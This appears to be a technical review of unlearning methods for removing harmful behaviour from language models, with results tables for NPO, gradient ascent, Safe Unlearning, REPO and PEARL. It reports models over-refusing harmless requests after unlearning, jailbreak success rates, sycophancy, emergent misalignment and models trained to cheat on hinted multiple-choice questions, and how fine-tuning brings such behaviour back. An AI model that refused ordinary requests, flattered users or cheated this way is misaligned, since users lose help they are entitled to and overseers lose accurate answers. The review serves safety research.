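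A model may refuse to answer while still having the knowledge it was meant to unlearn, as *Decoupling Knowledge Forgetting and Refusal Learning in MLLM Unlearning* (2026) points out for models that handle both images and text. The paper therefore aims for "honest ignorance", in which the model has lost the knowledge and admits it. For harmful behaviour, refusal is most of the goal, and intact knowledge matters mainly if a user can get past the refusal.

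In *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning* (2026), a small Llama 3.2 model refused none of 400 questions about invented authors after unlearning with SimNPO. Its answers became less coherent as the paper's added loss term grew stronger. The forgetting score didn't reflect this, because any output that fails to reproduce the original answer scores well.

### Refusals of harmful and harmless requests

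To test for side effects, Zhao and colleagues built MUBench, a benchmark of 18 datasets. Four datasets contain harmful prompts and twelve test general ability. The other two, XSTest and OKTest, contain harmless questions that sound alarming, such as "What's the best way to gut a fish?" Questions like these are needed to detect a model that has only learned to tell one dataset from another.

One study applied seven methods to the 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 Chat, Mistral Instruct and Vicuna. The forget set was 1,400 harmful examples from BeaverTails, and the retain set came from TruthfulQA. The table covers gradient ascent, gradient ascent with mismatched answers, and NPO, all with a KL term on the retain set. HarmfulQA is one of the harmful datasets. MT-Bench tests multi-turn conversations, which GPT-4o rates from 1 to 10.

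| Model and training | Refusals on HarmfulQA | Refusals on XSTest (harmless) | Refusals on OKTest (harmless) | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama 2 Chat**, original | 67.2% | 8.0% | 4.7% | 4.96 |
| Gradient ascent | 95.9% | 98.7% | 56.3% | 2.65 |
| Gradient ascent + mismatch | 92.5% | 99.7% | 53.0% | 3.55 |
| NPO | 92.8% | 54.8% | 49.7% | 4.07 |
| **Mistral Instruct**, original | 14.5% | 0.0% | 1.3% | 5.64 |
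| Gradient ascent | 18.9% | 1.2% | 5.7% | 5.84 |
| Gradient ascent + mismatch | 48.6% | 6.4% | 4.0% | 5.64 |
| NPO | 89.4% | 11.6% | 7.3% | 5.49 |
| **Vicuna**, original | 28.7% | 0.0% | 1.3% | 5.21 |
| Gradient ascent | 41.5% | 0.4% | 2.3% | 4.73 |
| Gradient ascent + mismatch | 41.2% | 0.4% | 2.0% | 5.20 |
| NPO | 79.3% | 8.8% | 13.3% | 5.06 |

After gradient ascent, Llama 2 refused almost every harmful question, but it also refused almost every harmless question in XSTest. Its MT-Bench score nearly halved. Zhao and colleagues attribute the drop mainly to over-refusal, because the model declined ordinary requests or criticised their wording. The average score on the other ability tests, most of them multiple-choice, fell only from 51.3 to 47.9. Its TruthfulQA score rose from 37.8 to 40.4, so a developer who tested ordinary behaviour only on the retain data would have seen an improvement.

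The paper concludes that unlearning faces a "trilemma" between safety, over-refusal and general ability. That describes Llama 2 well, but NPO raised refusals of plain harmful questions by 75 points on Mistral and 51 on Vicuna, while over-refusal on XSTest rose by 9 to 12 points and MT-Bench scores fell by 0.15. Zhao and colleagues overlook these results when they write that unlearning made only Llama 2 significantly safer. NPO did much less against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safety training. After unlearning, jailbreaks still succeeded 76% of the time on Mistral and 86% on Vicuna, compared with 87% on both before.

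None of the other four methods clearly increased refusals of harmful requests without also increasing refusals of safe ones. RMU, which disturbs the model's internal activations on harmful text, hardly changed any of the three models, and neither did SKU, which subtracts the weight changes that come from training on harmful data. A related method, Ethos, raised Vicuna's refusals to 92% on HarmfulQA, but also to 35% on XSTest, which tests whether models refuse safe prompts.

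These refusal rates are hard to compare with other results. Zhao and colleagues stopped each run once the model could no longer produce meaningful answers, to avoid blank or random text. The rates therefore show what unlearning can achieve with careful early stopping and don't measure how often it ends in nonsense. Their classifier also counts an answer as a refusal if it disputes the question's premise, presents both sides, adds a disclaimer or admits ignorance.

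### Where the refusals come from

The forget set contained no refusals, so the models must have learned to refuse before unlearning. Zhao and colleagues compared Llama 2's hidden states on harmful prompts it originally refused with those on prompts it answered, and found two clearly separate groups. Gradient ascent moved the hidden states for harmful prompts towards the refusal group. It moved those for the harmless XSTest questions in the same direction, which would explain the over-refusal.

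This fits the four-answer example, in which most of the probability taken from a harmful answer goes to the most likely alternative. Llama 2 Chat already refused two thirds of the harmful questions, so that alternative was often a refusal. Vicuna comes from the same base model and received gradient ascent with the same settings, but it had learned from ordinary conversations, without Llama 2 Chat's preference training. After gradient ascent, it refused only 42% of the HarmfulQA questions.

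Two versions of another model, Zephyr, gave a similar result. Gradient ascent cut the average jailbreak success rate from 74% to 61% on the version trained with DPO, but raised it from 77% to 85% on the version trained only with supervised fine-tuning. Unlearning may therefore depend on earlier preference training to produce refusals, even though its main appeal is that it doesn't need examples of good answers.

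Over-refusal can be much rarer when a model is trained both to give a specific refusal and to keep answering related harmless questions. The method in *Unlearning That Lasts* trains a model to answer "No idea" to questions about certain facts, and uses a retain set of questions on related topics. Of 4,000 answers to the retain-set questions and paraphrases of them, 3.4% were refusals and another 0.8% were broken repetitions of refusal words. The combined rate varied from 0.5% for questions about space missions to 9.0% for questions on topics close to the Cod Wars. The test favours the method, because the questions came from the retain set and a list of facts has much clearer boundaries than harmfulness.

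### The G-effect

MUBench measures the damage after unlearning. Wang and colleagues, in *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives*, follow it during training with a quantity they call the **G-effect**, the dot product from the earlier section on gradient ascent. Let $R(\mathcal{D};\theta)$ be the model's prediction loss on some test data $\mathcal{D}$, and $\mathcal{L}_u$ the unlearning loss. The G-effect is

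$$e=\nabla_\theta R(\mathcal{D};\theta)\cdot\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_u(\theta)$$

A training step with a small learning rate $\eta$ changes the parameters by $-\eta\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_u$, so it changes the prediction loss by about $-\eta e$, where $e$ is the G-effect. The loss therefore rises when $e$ is negative. Wang and colleagues compute the G-effect separately for the forget data, where it should be strongly negative, and for the data the model should keep, where it should be zero or positive.

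In the GradDiff example, the gradient ascent part of the step has a G-effect of −100 on the forget data and −2 on the retain data. The damage is much smaller than the unlearning, but it can still add up over many steps.

For NPO, the G-effect is the average of the gradient ascent effects of the individual examples, each multiplied by its weight $W$. Suppose example A has an effect of −10 on the forget data and −1 on the retain data, while example B has effects of −10 and −8. Gradient ascent weights them equally, so the average effects are −10 and −4.5. If NPO gives A a weight of 0.9 and B a weight of 0.1, the averages become −5 and −0.85. Unlearning is half as strong, but the damage to performance on the retain data falls by about four fifths.

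Wang and colleagues found that, on TOFU, NPO tends to give more weight to examples that do little damage. Those examples also tend to contribute less to unlearning, which helps explain why NPO unlearns more weakly. The weighting is also imperfect, since many of the most damaging examples had middling weights of 0.4 to 0.6 at $\beta=1$.

Gradient ascent and NPO also differ over the course of training. Gradient ascent did more unlearning than damage for roughly the first 20 of 60 steps, before the damage caught up. NPO's effects were smaller on both kinds of data and faded sooner, and raising $\beta$ made them smaller and shorter-lived still. At $\beta=1$ and $\beta=2$, NPO did less damage than unlearning. (One sentence in the paper reverses this comparison, but the accompanying explanation and the appendix support this reading.) As $\beta$ falls, the two effects grow and become more alike,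 until NPO behaves like gradient ascent.

NPO's milder damage makes up for its weaker unlearning when $\beta$ is fairly large, but the common setting of 0.1 is well below that range. Raising $\beta$ is not an easy solution for harmful answers, because NPO's weight then shrinks even faster on long texts.

NPO looks worse in the final TOFU results than it does by its G-effect. The table gives extraction strength for Llama 2 7B. This score is higher when the model needs less of an answer to complete the rest. Each cell lists the score for retained answers (higher is better), then for forgotten ones (lower is better). All methods include a KL term, and NPO uses $\beta=0.5$.

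| Method | Forget 1% | Forget 5% | Forget 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.83 / 0.80 | 0.83 / 0.77 | 0.83 / 0.83 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.43 / 0.06 | 0.03 / 0.00 | 0.00 / 0.00 |
| NPO | 0.48 / 0.12 | 0.17 / 0.08 | 0.13 / 0.14 |
| NPO with a weight for each token | 0.52 / 0.03 | 0.50 / 0.02 | 0.45 / 0.02 |
| Gradient ascent weighted by token probability | 0.67 / 0.08 | 0.47 / 0.01 | 0.66 / 0.03 |
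| Training on replacement answers | 0.75 / 0.84 | 0.56 / 0.84 | 0.56 / 0.84 |

When the task was to forget 1% of the authors, NPO preserved slightly more than gradient ascent but left twice as much of the material the model was supposed to forget. On the larger tasks, NPO was clearly better only because gradient ascent had destroyed almost everything. The two methods that weight individual tokens did much better than both NPO and gradient ascent.

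Training on replacement answers left the answers meant to be forgotten at least as easy to extract as before. This supports the concern that a model can learn a new reply, such as a refusal, without losing the old one.

The G-effect approximates the result of small steps, and Wang and colleagues warn that prediction loss can be a misleading measure of what a model knows. A developer worried about over-refusal could compute the G-effect for good answers to harmless questions that sound alarming, and see at which step the damage begins.

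### Sycophancy and creative writing

A side effect could also be an improvement. In their November 2026 study of sycophancy, discussed in the section on NPO, Ling and colleagues report that models became more creative when they unlearned agreeing with the user.

Their method, p-NPO, replaces SimNPO's average loss per token with a weighted average:

$$\bar\ell^{\,w}=\frac{\sum_t w_t\big(-\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\big)}{\sum_t w_t},\qquad \mathcal{L}_{p\text{-NPO}}=-\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}_F}\big[\log\sigma(\beta\,\bar\ell^{\,w})\big]$$

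The weight $w_t$ is 0.05 for the first token, 0.1 for the next 14 and 1 for the rest. In a 100-token answer, the first 15 tokens have less than 2% of the total weight, compared with 15% under SimNPO. Doubling the weight of the opening tokens made unlearning worse on both models, which supports the idea that stock opening phrases are a shortcut.

The training also had a positive component, a retain set of answers that the model had written under instructions not to be sycophantic, but its weight was only 0.065.

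In the table, "sycophancy" is the average share of answers that match the user's stated view on language research, politics and philosophy. Random choice would give about 45%. In the noun test, the model must name ten unrelated nouns, and the score measures how far apart their meanings are. For the story score, Claude 4.5 Sonnet rates stories against a fixed set of criteria. The last column is the share of comparisons in which a judge preferred the trained model's story to the original model's.

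| Model and training | Sycophancy | Noun test | Story score | Story wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama 3 8B**, original | 90.4% | 81.6 | 40.2 | – |
| DPO | 90.5% | 82.3 | 34.2 | 48.9% |
| NPO | 63.6% | 81.8 | 42.6 | 68.8% |
| SimNPO | 49.8% | 81.9 | 41.1 | 83.7% |
| p-NPO | 49.0% | 82.5 | 42.0 | 88.2% |
| **Qwen2.5 7B**, original | 90.9% | 71.3 | 31.1 | – |
| DPO | 90.8% | 72.1 | 20.7 | 50.2% |
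| NPO | 88.5% | 72.8 | 34.1 | 57.3% |
| SimNPO | 79.2% | 73.0 | 33.6 | 61.6% |
| p-NPO | 77.5% | 73.2 | 34.2 | 70.5% |

DPO left sycophancy unchanged, but the run was too weak to show what well-tuned DPO would achieve. It made a single pass over 400 pairs written by GPT-4o on four GPUs, or about six updates, at a very low learning rate. The unlearning runs were equally short but changed the models much more.

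The reduction in sycophancy was also much smaller in a more natural test. Ling and colleagues asked 1,000 trivia questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer. p-NPO reduced how often Llama adopted the wrong answer from 41.0% to 38.7%, and how often Qwen did from 63.6% to 56.5%. The models still accepted correct suggestions almost as often as before, so p-NPO did not make them disagree with users indiscriminately.

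The creativity gain looks largest in the story comparisons, where the judge is a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained to predict which of two stories would get more votes on Reddit. It preferred p-NPO's stories to the original Llama's 88% of the time, but the story score Claude gave rose by less than two points. The small judge may be responding to a change of style that barely raises Claude's score.

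The drop in sycophancy also seems unlikely to have caused the gain. NPO hardly reduced Qwen's sycophancy but raised its story score as much as p-NPO did. On Llama, NPO reduced sycophancy the least of the three unlearning methods and produced the highest story score. Ling and colleagues report a correlation of −0.96 between sycophancy and creativity across 30 Llama checkpoints, but many of these checkpoints come from the same training runs. Two quantities that both change steadily during training would correlate strongly even if neither affected the other.

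Three controls used the same method with different forget sets. When Llama unlearned its own ordinary helpful answers, it won only 4.5% of the story comparisons. Swapping the forget and retain sets also made its stories much worse. These results rule out the idea that unlearning just any text makes a model more creative. The first control also raised Llama's noun score to 87.2, higher than any other method did, so a model can have a high noun score and still write very poorly.

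In the third control, the models unlearned answers they had written when instructed to be safe. Llama's story score rose to 41.1, about the same as after unlearning sycophancy with SimNPO, while Qwen's fell to 18.0. The benefit therefore depends on the model as well as the behaviour. Ling and colleagues say they have not established a causal link. The study is evidence that unlearning one habit can improve story writing in two small models, at least according to some automated judges, but not that unlearning has a general benefit.

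Unlearning one narrow behaviour can make a model behave worse elsewhere. In *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment*, Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2025) found that narrow unlearning with NPO weakened safe behaviour in unrelated domains. Ordinary training on examples from those domains repaired much, but not all, of the damage.

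## Whether unlearned behaviour stays away

After unlearning, a developer can make three different claims about a harmful behaviour: the model no longer shows it on prompts in the forget set, it no longer shows it on unseen prompts, and it won't show it after further training. The third claim matters because developers routinely fine-tune models for new tasks, and anyone can fine-tune a model whose weights are public.

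### What a low probability establishes

Training on negative examples lowers the probability of the listed answers, which is easy to check. This drop supports at most the claim about the forget set, and it may not support even that, because training can shift the probability to another harmful answer to the same prompt, as in the four-answer example.

The probability of a listed answer also gives no information about the factor $K$ in Ren and Sutherland's formula, which governs how far training on one prompt carries over to unseen ones. Yao and colleagues found far fewer harmful answers to unseen prompts, but those prompts came from the same dataset as the forget set. Microsoft Research's *Forgotten, or just hidden?* (2026), which studies facts rather than behaviour, reports that information can still be recovered from a model that has passed standard forgetting tests.

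Further training can also undo unlearning in fewer steps than the unlearning took. In the simplified model from the section on NPO, 1,000 steps at $\beta=0.1$ lower the log-probability of the bad answer by 53. Ordinary training on the same answer doesn't have NPO's fading weight, so each step raises the log-probability by 1, and about 53 steps would restore it. A long NPO run therefore doesn't necessarily make the unlearning last.

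### Safe Unlearning

Jailbreak prompts for the same harmful question can look very different, but the harmful answers they produce are much alike. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Unlearning*, therefore expected unlearning the answers to protect against jailbreaks that the model had never seen. (They are a different group from the Zhang and colleagues who proposed NPO.) Their loss has three parts:

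$$\mathcal{L}=L_R+a\,L_{\text{refusal}}+b\,L_{\text{NPO}}$$

$L_R$ is the ordinary prediction loss on helpful answers to harmless questions, and $L_{\text{refusal}}$ is the same loss on refusals of harmful questions. $L_{\text{NPO}}$ is the NPO loss on harmful answers, up to a constant factor. The constants $a$ and $b$ set the weights.

The training set has only 100 harmful questions, each with one refusal written by ChatGPT and five harmful answers from a model without safety training. To vary the harmful answers, the researchers sampled 20 per question and kept the five that overlapped least in wording. They also added 500 harmless questions with answers from GPT-4, but included no jailbreak prompts.

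The tests used the training questions, paraphrases of them and 317 new questions, each asked plainly and inside 20 jailbreak prompts. The table gives the share of jailbreak prompts that drew an unsafe reply, for the training questions and for 100 of the new ones. "Any phrasing" is the share of those 100 new questions that drew an unsafe reply in at least one phrasing.

| Model and training | Jailbreaks, training questions | Jailbreaks, new questions | Any phrasing, new questions | Refusals on XSTest (harmless) |
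|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Vicuna 7B**, original | 84.1% | 82.6% | 100% | 8.0% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 57.0% | 68.6% | 100% | 30.0% |
| DPO | 5.6% | 11.9% | 87% | 37.2% |
| Gradient ascent with a floor | 3.0% | 6.1% | 55% | 32.8% |
| Safe Unlearning | 1.4% | 4.4% | 45% | 24.0% |
| **Mistral 7B Instruct**, original | 76.7% | 79.8% | 100% | 3.6% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 28.9% | 38.5% | 100% | 26.4% |
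| DPO | 9.7% | 14.5% | 88% | 13.2% |
| Gradient ascent with a floor | 2.8% | 11.3% | 77% | 18.8% |
| Safe Unlearning | 2.0% | 6.9% | 70% | 19.6% |

The supervised fine-tuning run is Safe Unlearning without the NPO term, so the difference between the two rows shows the effect of training against the bad answers. This training adds almost nothing on plain harmful questions, because training on refusals alone already cut unsafe replies to less than 2%. Against jailbreaks, it accounts for most of the improvement. With only 20 harmful questions in the training set, Safe Unlearning cut Vicuna's rate of unsafe replies to new questions from 82.6% to 7.7%.

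DPO also lowers the probability of harmful answers, and it did far better than supervised fine-tuning. But in preliminary tests it often made the refusals less likely too, which is the likelihood displacement that Razin and colleagues describe. The models then replied to jailbreaks with nonsense. Plain gradient ascent produced so much repetitive nonsense, even when combined with the two other loss terms, that the paper gives no attack rates for it. The version in the table stops the ascent once the loss reaches a set level.

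The refusals are also necessary. When Zhang, Yang and colleagues removed the refusal term in a later experiment on newer Llama and Mistral models, the models replied to harmful questions with meaningless repetition. This is evidence for combining good and bad examples rather than using bad examples alone.

Safe Unlearning raised both models' refusal rate on harmless XSTest questions by 16 percentage points. Supervised fine-tuning raised it by more, so the refusal examples are probably the main cause.

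The "any phrasing" column is a much stricter test, and the behaviour had not gone away by this measure. After Safe Unlearning, Vicuna still gave at least one unsafe reply to 45% of the new questions, and Mistral did so for 70%. The paper notes that many of these replies only agree to help and describe no harmful action, so the true rates may be considerably lower.

In the same experiments, a low probability of known harmful answers was a poor sign that the model would reply safely. Gradient ascent with a floor made harmful answers to the training questions much less likely than Safe Unlearning did, with Vicuna's perplexity on those answers at about 4.8 billion, compared with 2.8 million. Yet after gradient ascent Vicuna still gave an unsafe reply to at least one phrasing of 67% of the questions, compared with 34% after Safe Unlearning.

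The method also works on larger models. The latest version of the paper, *From Theft to Bomb-Making* (May 2025), adds tests on Qwen2.5 models with 3, 14 and 32 billion parameters. Hand-written jailbreaks succeeded 43% to 46% of the time before training and less than 1% afterwards, while scores for ordinary conversation changed little. *JPU* (2026), which proposes a competing defence, reports attack success rates of 0.6% to 15.7% for Safe Unlearning on a different set of tests. The competing defence did better on nearly all of them.

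### Do harmful answers share internal features?

Zhang, Yang and colleagues attribute the generalisation to features that harmful answers to different questions share. When they plotted a model's hidden states in two dimensions, harmful answers formed one cluster and harmless answers another. Unlearning also lowered the probability of words in harmful answers that were not in the training data. In one answer to an unseen question, the probability of the word "criminal" fell from 0.51 to 0.00004.

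Stock phrases account for part of this. The word "Here", which often opens a list of instructions, became very unlikely after harmful questions, but its probability stayed at about 0.93 after an ordinary question on business etiquette, so the model had learned more than just to avoid the word. It still gave useful answers to at least 97 of 100 harmless questions on related subjects, such as how a city's water supply works.

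The plot is weak evidence for the explanation because its harmless answers respond to harmless questions, so the clusters could reflect subject matter as much as harmfulness. The method's failures are better evidence. It does worst on subtle harms, such as biased judgements, and on requests such as persuasive articles that distort history, for which two harmful answers may share no arguments. If generalisation depends on shared content, it should be weak in these cases.

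A more direct test is to disable whatever produces one type of harmful answer and see whether other types disappear too. Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, did this by setting individual weights to zero. For each weight $w$, they computed

$$I(w)=w\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial w}$$

where $L$ is the prediction loss on harmful answers. Setting $w$ to zero changes the loss by approximately $-I(w)$. If a weight of 0.5 has a gradient of −0.2, its score is −0.1, and removing it raises the loss on harmful answers by about 0.1. The researchers removed the weights with the most negative scores, except those that mattered for ordinary tasks.

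Removing between 0.0005% and 0.001% of the weights sharply reduced harmful answers, even under strong jailbreaks. In a model with 8 billion parameters, that is about 40,000 to 80,000 weights. The models kept most of their general abilities, but they followed instructions less well and refused too often.

Removing weights chosen from one type of harm also affected the others. For example, removing the weights behind answers about malware substantially reduced hate speech and instructions for physical harm, even though the researchers had excluded prompts that belonged to both the training and the test category. The sets of weights for different harms overlapped considerably with each other but barely overlapped with the weights for trivia questions. Removing random weights of similar size had no comparable effect.

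This is much stronger evidence for shared features than the plot, because it tests cause and effect. But it can't fully explain the success of Safe Unlearning. Orgad and colleagues could separate harmful answers from general ability mainly in models with alignment training. Mistral 7B Instruct, which has no explicit alignment training, showed no such separation once they discounted the effect of refusals, yet Safe Unlearning worked well on a version of that model. Unlearning may work without this separation, or the refusal examples may help create it.

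The study also shows that a change can generalise widely but not last. Fine-tuning on harmful examples largely restored the models' harmful answers, although some of these looked like harmful advice but had no usable content. The study removed weights instead of using unlearning, but the models evidently stored some of their harmful knowledge in the weights that remained.

### Erasing the representation

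Gradient ascent, NPO and DPO change the probabilities of answers. *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization* (Mohammadi Sepahvand, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2026) argues that these changes are easy to undo because the internal features behind the answers remain. The paper's method, REPO, tries to remove those features.

REPO trains on pairs of texts that continue the same prompt, one toxic and one not. A small second network, the discriminator, reads the language model's hidden state at each token and estimates the probability that the text is toxic. The discriminator learns to minimise its prediction loss $L_{\text{disc}}$, while the language model minimises

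$$\alpha\,L_{\text{KL}}-(1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{disc}}$$

The KL term keeps the model's predictions on non-toxic text close to the original model's. Because of the minus sign, training pushes the model to increase the discriminator's loss. That loss is about 0.11 when the discriminator gives the right label a probability of 0.9, and about 0.69 when it can only guess.

If toxic and non-toxic continuations of a prompt had the same last hidden state at some point, the model would compute the same logits and predict the same next token after both. In practice the match is only approximate. A discriminator with one small hidden layer may also miss features that a larger one would find. When the researchers used a simpler discriminator with GPT-2 Small, the toxicity score on unfamiliar prompts was 0.24 instead of 0.19.

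The researchers tested whether the unlearning lasted by training the unlearned models for three more epochs, either on ten of the toxic texts or on non-toxic texts only. The models were given prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, which was not part of the training data. Each score below is the average probability, as estimated by an automated tool, that a reader would find a continuation toxic.

| Model and method | After unlearning | After further training on toxic texts | After further training on non-toxic texts |
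|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-2 Medium** (originally 0.513) | | | |
| REPO | 0.206 | 0.294 | 0.207 |
| NPO | 0.230 | 0.377 | 0.245 |
| DPO | 0.224 | 0.357 | 0.237 |
| RMU | 0.363 | 0.463 | 0.362 |
| Circuit Breakers | 0.332 | 0.678 | 0.314 |
| **Gemma 2B** (originally 0.486) | | | |
| REPO | 0.215 | 0.257 | 0.216 |
| NPO | 0.439 | 0.461 | 0.453 |
| DPO | 0.244 | 0.304 | 0.304 |
| RMU | 0.356 | 0.579 | 0.344 |
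| Circuit Breakers | 0.412 | 0.402 | 0.421 |

On GPT-2 Medium, training on ten toxic texts undid about half of the improvement from NPO and DPO, compared with 29% for REPO. On Gemma, REPO lost 15% of its improvement and DPO lost 25%. NPO had hardly reduced Gemma's toxicity, so its result there is little evidence about durability. Training on non-toxic texts had little effect in most cases, although it reversed as much of DPO's improvement on Gemma as training on toxic texts did.

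Changing hidden states is not enough to make unlearning last. RMU and Circuit Breakers also change them, but both reduced toxicity less than DPO did and, in three of the four cases, lost more of that reduction afterwards. The authors attribute REPO's advantage to treating each token separately. When they averaged hidden states over segments of text instead, the changes spread to harmless words and the trade-off between toxicity and general ability worsened.

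Some of REPO's durability may also come from its higher learning rate rather than from its loss. On GPT-2 Medium, REPO's learning rate was five times that of NPO and DPO, and on Gemma it was ten times NPO's and five times DPO's. REPO also changed the weights more, and Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues cite earlier evidence that models further from their starting weights are harder to return to their old behaviour.

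These are small base models that continue text, and the task was to avoid toxic language, so the results may not carry over to a chat model that has to refuse harmful requests. REPO also needs a non-toxic text for every toxic one. The comparison does not include gradient ascent.

### Training a model to recover

He, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*, gave larger models a bad behaviour, tried several ways of suppressing it, and then trained the models further to see whether it returned.

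One behaviour has a narrow trigger, a hint in the prompt that points to a wrong answer. The model cheats on multiple-choice questions when the hint is present and otherwise answers normally. The other behaviour, known as emergent misalignment, has no clear trigger. After fine-tuning on insecure code, the model gives harmful replies to unrelated questions.

PEARL is a variant of GRPO, a method related to PPO that compares several sampled answers to the same prompt. Under GRPO, the model learns little once the bad behaviour is rare. Suppose GRPO samples four answers, and a good answer earns a reward of 1 and a bad one −1. If all four are good, every reward equals the average, so the model doesn't change. Zhang, Yang and colleagues similarly suggest that Llama 2 Chat is weak against jailbreaks because, after supervised safety training, it produced too few harmful answers for PPO to penalise.

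PEARL therefore also starts some answers from the beginning of a saved bad answer, cut off at a random point, and rewards the model for recovering. If one of four continuations recovers, the rewards are 1, −1, −1 and −1. Subtracting their average (−0.5) and dividing by their standard deviation (about 0.87) gives the recovery a weight of +1.73 and each failure −0.58. PEARL trains only on the continuation and uses the bad answer as a starting point, whereas gradient ascent trains the model to make the bad answer less likely.

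The table gives results for the cheating behaviour. The cheating rate is the share, of the questions the model gets right without a hint, on which it switches to the planted wrong option when the hint is added. The gradient ascent baseline includes a retain loss on questions without hints, so it is GradDiff.

| Training | GPT-OSS-20B: accuracy with hint | GPT-OSS-20B: cheating | GPT-OSS-20B: cheating after 2,000 more bad examples | Qwen3-4B: accuracy with hint | Qwen3-4B: cheating |
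|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before suppression | 14.0% | 70.3% | – | 9.7% | 71.9% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 51.1% | 5.9% | 35.5% | 45.6% | 3.9% |
| GradDiff | 31.8% | 44.7% | – | 0.7% | 0.6% |
| GRPO | 50.8% | 6.6% | 36.3% | 1.3% | 74.8% |
| PEARL | 55.4% | 2.0% | 21.8% | 48.1% | 1.6% |

GradDiff did badly on both models, in opposite ways. GPT-OSS-20B still cheated on 45% of the questions it got right without a hint. Qwen3-4B had the lowest cheating rate in the table, but it answered almost no question correctly when the prompt contained a hint, even though it scored 39.5% without hints. This looks like the shortcut that Yao and colleagues warn about, with the hint as the cue to fail.

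No method fully prevented the behaviour from returning. After training on 2,000 more examples of cheating, GPT-OSS-20B cheated least with PEARL, but its cheating rate was still more than ten times what it had been before that training. On Qwen3-4B, the effect of supervised fine-tuning lasted better than PEARL's after the same number of examples. Training on 6,000 unrelated reasoning examples raised GPT-OSS-20B's cheating rate less, from 5.9% to 11.1% with supervised fine-tuning and from 2.0% to 4.1% with PEARL.

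For emergent misalignment, the researchers measured the share of harmful replies to eight open questions, with 100 replies to each. Before suppression, GPT-OSS-20B gave harmful replies 29.5% of the time. They then trained it on more insecure code:

| Training | After suppression | After 2,000 more examples | After 18,000 more examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning on safe answers | 3.8% | 7.2% | 14.8% |
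| Gradient ascent on the insecure code | 4.3% | 9.4% | 14.1% |
| Gradient ascent on harmful replies | 32.1% | 12.7% | 23.1% |
| GRPO, after brief fine-tuning | 3.2% | 4.3% | 6.3% |
| PEARL, after brief fine-tuning | 1.0% | 1.2% | 1.7% |

Gradient ascent on the insecure code worked about as well as supervised fine-tuning on safe answers, and its effect lasted about as long. This supports Yao and colleagues' claim that unlearning works well when the developer knows which training data caused the misbehaviour. Gradient ascent on the harmful replies did not reduce the behaviour. The behaviour then became less common during further training, probably because gradient ascent had damaged the model's coherence and ordinary training repaired it.

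PEARL's lead over GRPO comes partly from extra computation, since PEARL samples up to three times as many answers per prompt. When both methods used the same number of samples and no initial fine-tuning, the rate after 18,000 more examples was 1.5% for GRPO and 0.1% for PEARL. The model that judged the replies had also supplied PEARL's rewards, but PEARL was the most durable method according to three other judges as well.

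Training on unrelated reasoning data did not bring emergent misalignment back after any of the methods tested that way. Durability therefore depends on the behaviour and the later training data as well as the method. He and colleagues did not include NPO or DPO in their comparison. PEARL also needs a judge that can recognise the bad behaviour, and subtle or context-dependent harms would be harder to recognise than a planted wrong answer.
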